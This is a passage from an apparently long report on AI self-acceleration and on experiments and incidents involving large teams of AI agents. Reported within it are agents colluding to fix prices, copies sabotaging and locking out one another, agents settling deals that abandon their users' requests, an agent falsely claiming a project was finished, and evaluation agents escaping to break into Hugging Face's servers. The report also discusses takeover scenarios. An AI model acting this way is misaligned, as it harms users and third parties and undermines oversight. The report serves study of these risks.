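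The table shows three cases, all under the assumptions that the first doubling takes six months and that twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast.

| r | Months for each doubling of efficiency | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 17 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 15.5 years |

When r is 2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 20 months. No real process could reach that, but a program could improve a great deal before it reached a physical limit.

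AI does only part of the research today. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, therefore add two more numbers, and they expect progress to sustain its own acceleration if

r × (gain in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

Epoch's index rises 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Assuming that efficiency and research inputs have both tripled every year, r equals 1, and each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

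The true figure seems to be lower. Anthropic staff said in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. This is 9% a point over the 16 points since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported gains of between 1.4-fold and 2-fold, which is at most 4% a point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but that the effect is growing.

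This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, and inputs still triple, then r is 2.1 and the threshold drops from 15% to 7%. The 9% estimate would then be above the threshold, and a runaway would already have begun. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year, the threshold is over 40%. A company could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing its own figures for algorithmic progress and research spending.

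### The shortage of experiments

A million AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. If the stock of chips stayed the same, each researcher could run fewer experiments as their number grew, and additional ability would add less and less to the research. The middle number in the economists' condition would then shrink until the product fell below 1, and the acceleration would become a temporary boost.

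How soon this would happen depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite one inconclusive attempt to measure this from changes in wages and chip prices. A researcher who chooses experiments better needs fewer of them, but nobody knows how many fewer.

A boost could also end because AI is better at improving some parts of the process than others. Suppose training takes two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute for that step to zero, training would become only twice as efficient.

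Another objection is that past progress depended on growing compute. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers, using "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text. It might make a training run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times more efficient and one of 10^25 FLOP 4 times more efficient. Researchers who discovered it while compute was growing would credit the algorithm with the full 4-fold gain. During a software explosion the chip stock would barely grow, so they would gain much less from the next such idea. Past data would therefore make r look too high.

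Davidson thinks the error is small, because companies probably compare each new model with a recent one that used nearly as much compute. In another of his hypothetical examples, the correction lowers the measured yearly gain from about 3.3 to 2.5. That lowers r by about a quarter, which hardly matters if r is 2 but would change the outcome if r is just above 1.

More chips would weaken both objections, and AI could help pay for them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds the rest of the economy to the model, so that higher output pays for more research and progress in one field helps others. In a simple simulation with full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere, simulated growth becomes infinite within six years. That is too slow for foom, and it doesn't require one AI to outgrow all the others.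 It is closer to the economy-wide growth Hanson expected, but that doesn't make it less drastic.

### The jump in pretraining

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published data on how well 13 of the company's models predicted a fixed sample of its own code after pretraining. The results are in *log-perplexity*, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Lower values mean better predictions.

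Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to log-perplexity over time. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since, about seven times faster. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token used to rise by 2% a year and is now rising by 17% a year.

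This could be the start of a runaway, but OpenAI might simply have fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, and then used the chips that had accumulated in the meantime. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong thread, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together.

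The data fit this account well. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. So Ord was right about pretraining at OpenAI when he gave his interview, and the stall ended afterwards. Ord has since suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

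Raschka wanted to see the same models plotted against the compute used to train them. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from better algorithms rather than more chips, and only the improvement from algorithms would be evidence about r.

### What the models can do

Better prediction has not yet come with a similar jump in ability. Neither Epoch's capability index nor METR's own has broken its trend as the OpenAI data did, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on a METR research note of December 5. METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers.

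Models with similar pretraining losses can have different capability scores. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but notes there that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning. If those scores are on Epoch's index, the 22-point gap corresponds to about 30 times more effective compute.

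AI progress did speed up earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures around when models began to reason at length. Progress was steady throughout on the fourth, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

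A one-time speed-up in AI progress is different from a self-reinforcing one. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), an ongoing LessWrong thread, separates the index by company. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people credited Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents that helped with research. But nobody had explained OpenAI's that way, because the agents of 2024 were too weak, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic just adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. If AI research were reinforcing itself, each company should speed up repeatedly, but so far each has done so only once. However, the data are sparse, and a second speed-up would take time to detect.

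Direct tests of AI as a researcher give mixed results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the human technique, which lets a model teach itself from its own mistakes. They ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, and the best result was 15% of the human technique's gain. This is strong evidence that those models could not replace the people who invent new methods, but weaker evidence about r, because the experiment tested only one invention and AI can speed up research without inventing anything.

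OpenAI's figures show that AI agents help more with some research tasks than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents finish 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs its models. Even so, OpenAI says the share of its research compute going to coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months before July 2026 (quoted in Cunningham et al.). If algorithms haven't improved at a matching rate, that growth in inputs implies a lower r.

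### Slow takeoff or the start of a fast one

The data from 2026 can't yet distinguish between the two. In the table of doublings, processes with r = 2 and r = 1 have both completed exactly two doublings after a year. They separate clearly only in the second year, but the break in OpenAI's data is only ten months old. The chip stock was also growing the whole time, which could produce faster progress at any value of r.

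The finding that models reproduce 15% of one human advance counts against a takeoff within days or months, and OpenAI's curve makes a permanent plateau in pretraining less likely. Between these extremes, the same figures fit a steady climb, a one-time catch-up and an early runaway.

Christiano's test for takeoff depends on world output, but Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could accelerate in narrow abilities, such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, without much effect on the rest of the economy. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten of whom saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. By Christiano's measure, takeoff, slow or fast, has hardly begun. But a narrow acceleration could produce an AI that is very good at breaking into computers long before the acceleration showed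 up in growth figures.

If OpenAI's log-perplexity keeps falling by about 0.156 a year, the change of pace in February 2026 was probably a one-time shift. If the rate of decline keeps rising while training compute grows no faster than before, the loop is probably self-reinforcing.

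## Controlled experiments on groups of AI agents

A takeover by numbers and a patchwork AGI both require AI agents to achieve together what one agent could not achieve alone. Since late 2025, several research groups have tested whether agents can do this by giving the same tasks to single agents and to teams. Their results seem to conflict. In one large study, the average team did no better than a single agent, but in another, five agents that shared notes did as well as 33 agents working alone.

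### Teams on a fixed budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. It tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, using nine models, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every combination had the same tools and instructions, and each attempt had about the same reasoning budget, 4,800 tokens on average, however many agents shared it.

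In an *independent* team, the agents never communicate, and a program pastes their answers together. In a *centralised* team, a leader hands out the work and checks the results. In a *decentralised* team, the members debate one another. A *hybrid* team has a leader but also lets members exchange some messages directly. The table shows how the best and worst team structures on each benchmark compared with a single agent.

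| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
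| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative, so +81% means the success rate on financial analysis rose from 35% to 63%. Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all benchmarks and structures.

Financial analysis splits easily into parts. One agent could read news about regulation, another could go through company filings and a third could study the firm's operations, while the leader combined their findings. But in PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third agent did anything useful.

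Adding agents also usually lowered the score when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, although WorkBench was a partial exception. Kim and colleagues consider this their most robust finding, and it gave the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* its title, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

Talking used up much of the budget. The number of turns, meaning rounds of reasoning and response, followed a power law:

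turns = 2.72 × (number of agents + 0.5)^1.724

The measured exponent means that doubling a team roughly triples the number of turns. The number would only double if agents worked separately, and would roughly quadruple if every agent answered every other agent. With a fixed token budget, more turns means each must be shorter. A single agent took about 7 turns of 670 tokens each. By the formula, three agents take 24 turns of 200 tokens, and ten would take 157 turns of 31 tokens, or about one sentence each. Kim and colleagues concluded that beyond three or four agents, each has too few tokens left for its own reasoning.

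That limit is less firm than it sounds, because the formula describes averages over different team structures and most of the teams had no more than four agents. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash's performance kept improving with team size up to seven agents.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold and centralised teams 4.4-fold. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' records, of the extra work that errors caused, not of how often teams failed. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for single agents, so their failure rate was about 1.2 times as high. It makes sense that independent teams amplified errors more, because nobody checked their answers before the program pasted them together. But once Kim and colleagues accounted for other measures of coordination, error amplification by itself did not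 significantly predict success.

The study's statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in results. Each combination was tested on just 20 tasks from each of the two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, so the small differences in those rows are weak evidence. The gain in finance and the loss in planning are much too large to dismiss for that reason.

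### Teams that share their progress

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave teams of agents far more time and let them organise themselves. The agents were identical and had no leader or assigned roles. They shared a folder containing a message log and a record of scores. Each agent had to start with a different approach, and could adopt another agent's approach only after seeing that it gave clearly better results.

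One test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple-looking computer games in which players have to work out the rules, goal and controls by playing. Park and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all 25 public games, with 64 attempts at each game by a single agent and 20 by each size of team.

| Team size | Games solved by a team | Games solved by the best of as many independent agents | Independent agents needed to match the team |
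|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 13 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 2.2% | 33 |

A team of three therefore performed as well as 4.3 times as many independent agents, and a team of five performed as well as 6.6 times as many, or 33. The percentages are low because teams of five solved only four of the 25 games, but the effect on those four was large. Single agents failed LP85 in all 64 attempts, while teams of five solved it 65% of the time. A team of five used almost twice as many tokens as five independent agents, but 33 independent agents used nearly five times as many as the team.

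Teams also did well on research problems. In one, agents wrote a program to pack irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. The best of 20 three-agent teams filled 94.5% of the space in three hours. The best of 60 agents working alone, with the same total working time, filled 88.3%, and the best published result was 89.4%. One agent in the winning team suggested placing each piece where it would touch as many others as possible, but its own program was too slow. A second agent read the suggestion, wrote a faster version and took the lead. A third then counted contact with the sides of the rectangle as well.

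In another problem, four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had 96 hours to build the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. Working together, they got it down to 1,957 bytes, about the size of a page of text. The best of four independent agents reached 3,160 bytes, and the best known human result was 2,461. The final design combined two agents' work, including a version that had already fallen behind and would have been useless without the other agent's.

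Two things make the agents' win over the human result less impressive. The human result came from a small open-source model posted in 2024, which Park and colleagues compressed themselves to fit their format, and nobody had organised a serious human contest. The agents could also check their accuracy on the test images repeatedly, so luck with those images may have saved a few bytes. Neither point explains why the team did so much better than independent agents, which had the same AI model, time and access to the test.

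### Why sharing helps, and when it doesn't

Suppose a task has two steps. Agent A needs one hour for the first and nine for the second, while agent B needs eight hours and then two. Alone, each takes ten hours. If they share their results, A finishes the first step in one hour and B finishes the second in two more, so the team needs three. In general:

time for independent agents = the smallest of their total times

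time for a team = the sum of the fastest times for each step

The advantage of sharing discoveries grows quickly with the number of steps. Park and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which an agent is equally likely to make the next discovery at any moment. If a step takes one agent an hour on average, the chance that any of five independent agents finishes ten steps within five hours is about 15%, while a team of five that shares every discovery is almost certain to finish. For twenty steps in ten hours, the independent agents' chance falls below 2%, and the team is still almost certain to finish. Sharing gives no advantage on a task with a single step.

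The model assumes that agents can recognise real progress, share it without losing time and then search in different directions. If all five agents copy the same idea and search in the same places, they are no faster than one.

Independent agents did better than teams on small budgets, where the drawbacks of communication outweighed its benefits, and for about the first hour on the digit problem. When Park and colleagues made five agents share the number of moves that one agent normally gets, the team never got past the first level of LP85 and did worse than a single agent.

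The other situation was Terminal-Bench, where agents often can't tell whether they are making progress. Two communicating agents solved 60.7% of its 89 tasks, compared with 62.4% for two independent agents and 52.5% for one. The gap between the pairs is only one or two tasks. The scoring also favoured the independent pair, because it counted a success if either agent's answer was right, while a user without an answer key would have to guess which answer to trust.

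### How both studies can be right

The two studies had very different budgets. On the digit problem, the team caught up with the independent agents only after writing about 100,000 tokens, twenty times what Kim and colleagues allowed a whole team for one attempt. Their agents had to stop long before the benefits of sharing could make up for the tokens it used. Park's study found the same kind of failure when five agents had to split the moves allotted to one.

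The games, the packing problem and the digit problem also gave agents a clear sign of progress, whereas an agent halfway through fixing software may have no reliable score. Both studies used Terminal-Bench, and neither found a clear advantage for teams on it.

The tasks also differed in difficulty. Working alone, Sonnet 4.6 solved under 1% of the ARC games, far below the 45% at which Kim and colleagues found that extra agents stop helping. The studies used "independent" differently too. Kim's program pasted all the answers together, good and bad, while Park's comparison kept only the best one, which is much harder for a team to beat.

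Newer models probably also explain some of the difference, but they can make the team unnecessary. Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on ARC-AGI-3. A better model can therefore do alone what a team of five older agents managed on only four games. For Karnofsky's argument, this means the number of copies is a poor guide to power unless their ability is also known. A large population would matter most on problems still too hard for any single member.

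### Building software together

Software is a natural test of teamwork because the parts of a large program have to fit together. The title of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) refers to a book by Fred Brooks, who argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Wu, Liang and Hu had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications, such as an online shop and a library system, using a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. On most of the eight tasks, each agent used the fewest tokens on average in teams of about eight.

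This result is weak evidence about the best team size. Total token use rose with every increase in team size, and the test did not measure whether larger teams built better software. A team in which half the agents did nothing would have looked efficient, because idle agents lower the average token use per agent.

Wu and colleagues also tried a "surgical team", in which specialists mostly talk to a coordinator instead of to one another. If everyone can talk to everyone, 8 agents have 28 possible pairs and 32 have 496. With a coordinator, the number of links grows only in proportion to the team's size. On five small applications, better organisation helped the surgical team complete 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an older system for teams of agents. The surgical team used four times as many tokens and took almost six times as long. It did only slightly better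 than Claude Code working as a single agent, completing 86% of the functions compared with 82% and taking a third longer.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested larger groups on a larger job. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based fantasy game. They shared a forum and a code repository, and an agent that wanted to change the program had to propose the change and get it merged. Groups of 80 agents proposed 876 changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but merged few of them because the changes conflicted. Groups running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents did well at both working on shared files and merging the results.

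The newer models were clearly better at working together, but their games were still bad. The games ran too fast for people to play, and players could hardly understand what was on the screen. Appointing one agent as chief executive or assigning roles made little difference. The agents had no score for whether a game was fun, so they could not build on one another's improvements as Park's agents did.

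Searching for security flaws suits a group better, because agents can look in different places and check each find. Anthropic asked 45 agents running Mythos Preview to search 15 open-source projects and discuss their work on a forum. They found 266 new flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately, which were told to search only the core of each project, found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many flaws per token, but about half of its finds were outside the core. Within the core, both approaches used a similar number of tokens per flaw, so the group's main advantage was freedom to choose where to look. The model also mattered, since a group of the same size running Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

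### Combining different abilities

A patchwork AGI would need to combine agents that know different things, but the groups above mostly consisted of copies of one model. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Mixed teams with a leader scored 12.6 percentage points lower, on average, than teams using only the stronger model. Those that debated scored 2 points higher, mainly because of their stronger members. These teams mixed strong models with weak ones, so a patchwork of specialists might do better.

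Anthropic tested whether agents could combine knowledge split among them. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four shared pointed to the wrong choice, but each agent also knew something the others did not, and together these facts pointed to the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Most groups did worse when the information was divided because their members based their choice on what they all already knew.

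Prices may coordinate agents better than discussion does. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes an experiment in which agents bid virtual money for the chance to act and earned or lost money according to how much they contributed. They gradually specialised without anyone assigning them roles. On several tasks in areas such as mathematics, finance and chip design, groups of limited agents did better than a more powerful system working alone. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the patchwork that Tomašev and colleagues predicted.

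### Agreement without instructions

These groups all had a task. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) tested whether agents without one would agree when it made no difference what they agreed on. The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a University of Konstanz press release on AlphaGalileo.

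De Marzo and colleagues tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, most released in 2023 and 2024. Half the agents in a group began with one meaningless label, such as "k", and half with another, such as "z". A program then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of the others with their current labels, and asked it to choose which label to support. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward and no instruction to agree.

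Most models tended to follow the majority. If *m* is the share of agents with the first label minus the share with the second, the chance that an agent chooses the first label is approximately:

P(m) = ½ × [tanh(β × m) + 1]

The function *tanh* is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and β measures how strongly a model follows the majority. When β is 0, the agent picks either label with equal probability. Suppose 60% of the group has the first label, so that *m* is 0.2. If β is 1, the agent picks that label about 60% of the time, and the majority stays about the same size. If β is 3.5, it picks that label 80% of the time, so the majority grows. Physicists use the same equation to describe how the atoms in a magnet line up.

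Larger groups find it harder to agree completely because more agents might pick the other label by chance. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent picks the other label with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time, which is below one only when β is greater than half the natural logarithm of N. For 30 agents, β has to be at least 1.7, and for 1,000 agents, at least 3.5.

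For most models, β also fell as the list of other agents got longer. Llama 3 70B could reach full agreement in groups of up to about 30, GPT-4o in groups of about 80, and GPT-4 Turbo in groups of about 1,000, though De Marzo and colleagues ran only one GPT-4 Turbo simulation of that size. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000, the largest they tested. The limit generally rose exponentially with a model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Above the limit, the time needed to agree grew so fast that the group would in practice stay divided.

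For comparison, people are often said to maintain stable informal groups of 150 to 300, though researchers dispute the figure. The comparison is loose because human groups that size depend on relationships and shared history, while these agents only read a list.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the experiment and concluded that the limit depends on how well an agent can detect a small majority in a long list. Agents recognised a three-to-one majority perfectly at every group size, but became worse at spotting a narrow majority as the list grew. If this is right, showing agents the totals might remove the limit. However, De Marzo and colleagues had found that list length made little difference to how well models counted items, so poor counting is probably not the whole explanation.

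Agreeing on a label is very different from plotting against people. Both labels were equally good, so no agent gave anything up by switching. Conspirators would have to abandon the tasks their users gave them, and would have no public list of which agents were on their side. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) quotes De Marzo as saying that "a basic ingredient is in place", but does not quote him as saying that agents can already work together on complex tasks.

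If most agents do what their owners want, following the majority could protect people by putting pressure on a few hostile agents to conform. But conformity could also lead a whole group to misbehave. AlphaGalileo reports a follow-up study in which groups of agents that behaved well individually agreed on wrong decisions. According to Quadir's summary for City St George's, University of London, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) found that groups built from the same model and doing the same task can settle on opposite outcomes purely because one group is larger. Testing ten agents may therefore mislead a developer about how a thousand will behave.

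### Collusion and conflict

Agents have also cooperated against other people's interests when their instructions gave them a reason to. In another of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight agents sold the same product, and each had to maximise its own profit. When they could send private messages, they agreed on minimum prices within three rounds. Without private messages, they still used the public listings to match one another's prices. Banning private communication would therefore not be enough to prevent this kind of collusion.

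Coordinating on prices is fairly easy, however, because sellers all gain from high prices, can see what the others charge, and need to agree on only one number. A takeover would involve far more complicated actions, and the agents involved could not so easily check whether the others were doing their part.

Anthropic gave three copies of the same model conflicting instructions by asking each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies soon treated one another as deliberate opponents and sabotaged each other's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one copy locked the others out or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

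This is direct evidence against the idea that copies will automatically side with each other because they come from the same training run. Their tasks mattered more than their common origin. But the truces are evidence in the other direction, because in several runs the Mythos 5 copies arranged a contest to decide which language to use, and the losers then gave up what their users had asked for. In other successful runs, agents explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. As models get better at settling disputes, they may also get better at making agreements that their users have not approved.

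### From small teams to millions of agents

The largest groups in these studies did the simplest tasks. The 1,000 agents chose between two labels, the 80 agents failed to make a playable game, and the teams with the best results on hard problems had three to five members. Companies already run far larger teams on real problems, but without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much the teamwork helped.

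Neither scaling study supports a forecast for a million agents. Under Kim's formula, they would take about 60 billion turns, or 60,000 each. This only shows that a million agents could not work as a single discussion. They would need departments, markets or some other structure that limits who talks to whom. Park's multiplier rose from 4.3 to 6.6, but that trend rests on two team sizes, and Park and colleagues think returns may diminish beyond five agents.

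Large groups of AI agents may be more dangerous at tasks that give clear feedback. A group that breaks into computers or trades for profit quickly learns whether a method worked and can pass it on. A group trying to deceive a government for years has no reliable way to tell whether its methods are working, and it may fail completely the first time it makes a visible mistake. The experiments therefore support concern about large-scale hacking more than they support Karnofsky's full scenario, although some steps in that scenario, such as earning money and getting access to more machines, also give clear feedback.

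Large numbers of agents can also cause trouble without any increase in ability. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) found that when agents competed for scarce resources, more intelligent agents sometimes left the group worse off. In one of Anthropic's tests, agents shared a computer system that could handle only a limited number of jobs, and they all kept repeating their requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. Millions of similar agents could overload a market or a public service in the same way, because they would all react to a shortage at once.

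Many of the failures in these experiments may also be temporary. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points out that many teams of agents rely on written instructions, and predicts that developers will train future models for teamwork directly. The progress from Opus 4.6 to Sonnet 5 at merging code suggests that a weakness can shrink quickly. But training for teamwork needs tasks that someone can score, so agents will probably learn to cooperate on work such as programming long before they learn to cooperate on work whose success takes years to judge.

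## Large agent teams in use and the incidents of 2026

In 2026, outside controlled experiments, hundreds of agents built a web browser, a thousand wrote a famous mathematical proof in a form a computer can check, and about 700 broke into another company's servers without anyone asking them to. None of these teams had a comparison group, so only the details of each case can suggest how much the number of agents mattered.

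### Cursor's web browser

Cursor sells an AI-assisted code editor. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes the company's attempts to run hundreds of agents at once on a single program.

At first all the agents had equal status. Each one looked at a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. An agent had to lock the file while using it, so that two agents could not claim the same task. Agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents did about as much work as two or three. Lin then removed the lock and had the system reject an update only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This worked better, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks. No agent was responsible for the whole program, so they made small, safe changes and the project made no progress.

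Cursor then separated planning from programming. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the final design, in which a planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can assign parts of the project to sub-planners, which can divide them further. Each worker completes one task on its own copy of the program and sends a single report to the planner that requested the task. Workers never talk to one another, so they don't have to wait for a shared file, and every hard problem has a planner responsible for it.

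Cursor had tried simpler hierarchies first. One version had a single agent plan, supervise, review and merge everything. That agent stopped at random, did the workers' jobs itself and said the project was finished when it wasn't. Another version had one agent check all the work before it went into the program, but hundreds of workers ended up waiting for it.

The team also had to tolerate mistakes. When Cursor required every change to be perfect, one typing error could stop the whole project, because many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Allowing a small, steady number of errors let the system make up to 1,000 changes an hour. It ran for a week without human help. This approach is sensible for software, since someone can fix the errors before release.

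The browser was less impressive than the teamwork. It had over a million lines of code, and the agents used trillions of tokens, on the order of a million per line. Nearly all of it ran, but Cursor never meant the public to use it. An early version's design could not grow into a full browser. The agents also spent time on obscure features, paid little attention to speed until Cursor set time limits, and borrowed existing code despite instructions to build the browser from scratch. People corrected these problems by rewriting the instructions, so much of the judgement still came from them.

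A later experiment is better evidence that organisation matters. Cursor had an old and a new version of its agent system rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, with the same models and the same amount of time. It scored the results on tests it had held back. Using Grok 4.5, the new system passed 80% of the tests in four hours. The old one got so out of control that Cursor had to pause it before the second hour.

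A large program doesn't always need hundreds of agents. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. It could compile the core of the Linux operating system, and the work cost $20,000.

### A thousand agents on Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. Mathematicians had long wanted to *formalise* the proof, which means writing it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step.

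Anthropic's agents have now done this twice. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, published in September 2026, the first attempt ran from August 7 to 17 and proved every step. Anthropic published the second attempt in November and calls it a toy experiment. Martin (2026) describes it in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*.

| | September project | November project |
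|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Internal model similar to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Human direction during the run | One researcher | None |
| Coordination | Prove2Me, a platform for formal mathematics | A lead agent and a shared database |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Text written by the agents | 6 billion tokens | About 2 billion tokens |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |

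Early attempts at the September project failed because the agents lost track of what they had already done. Prove2Me solved this with a shared map that linked each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. An agent could split a statement into parts, and others could look up which parts were ready to work on.

In November, Anthropic tested whether agents could manage with ordinary tools. It gave them the theorem and 59 intermediate steps to prove, along with a one-sentence outline, the necessary definitions and 47 results from the earlier proof. One agent led 999 helpers. The agents used the shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. Cursor's shared file had served a similar purpose, but a database can handle changes from many users at once. An automatic grader checked each submitted proof.

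The first problems were with the hardware. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one machine, the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power so often that more than half of the runs had to stop or restart. Anthropic then gave each agent its own virtual machine. The virtual machines had no internet access and could reach the database and the model only through one gateway. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, checked every command and file edit before it took effect. A separate monitor reviewed all the team's actions afterwards.

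The second project was about nine times faster, but much of the gain did not come from having more agents:

speed-up = 264 hours ÷ 28.7 hours ≈ 9.2 ≈ 3 (less text to write) × 3.1 (more text written per hour)

The agents needed to write only a third as much text, probably because the model was better and they started with a list of steps and 47 finished results. The team wrote about three times as much text per hour, although it had at least ten times as many agents if "dozens" means fewer than a hundred. Each of the 1,000 agents wrote only 19 tokens a second on average. Many may have spent a lot of time waiting for Lean to check a proof or for another agent to finish.

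A single agent writing 100 tokens a second without stopping would need almost eight months to write 2 billion tokens, so finishing in a little over a day required a large team. But the project doesn't show that the team could prove anything one agent couldn't prove eventually, and Wiles had already found the ideas behind the proof.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its network. The company had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own.

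OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to obtain a secret code, known as a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in early July. Each was supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

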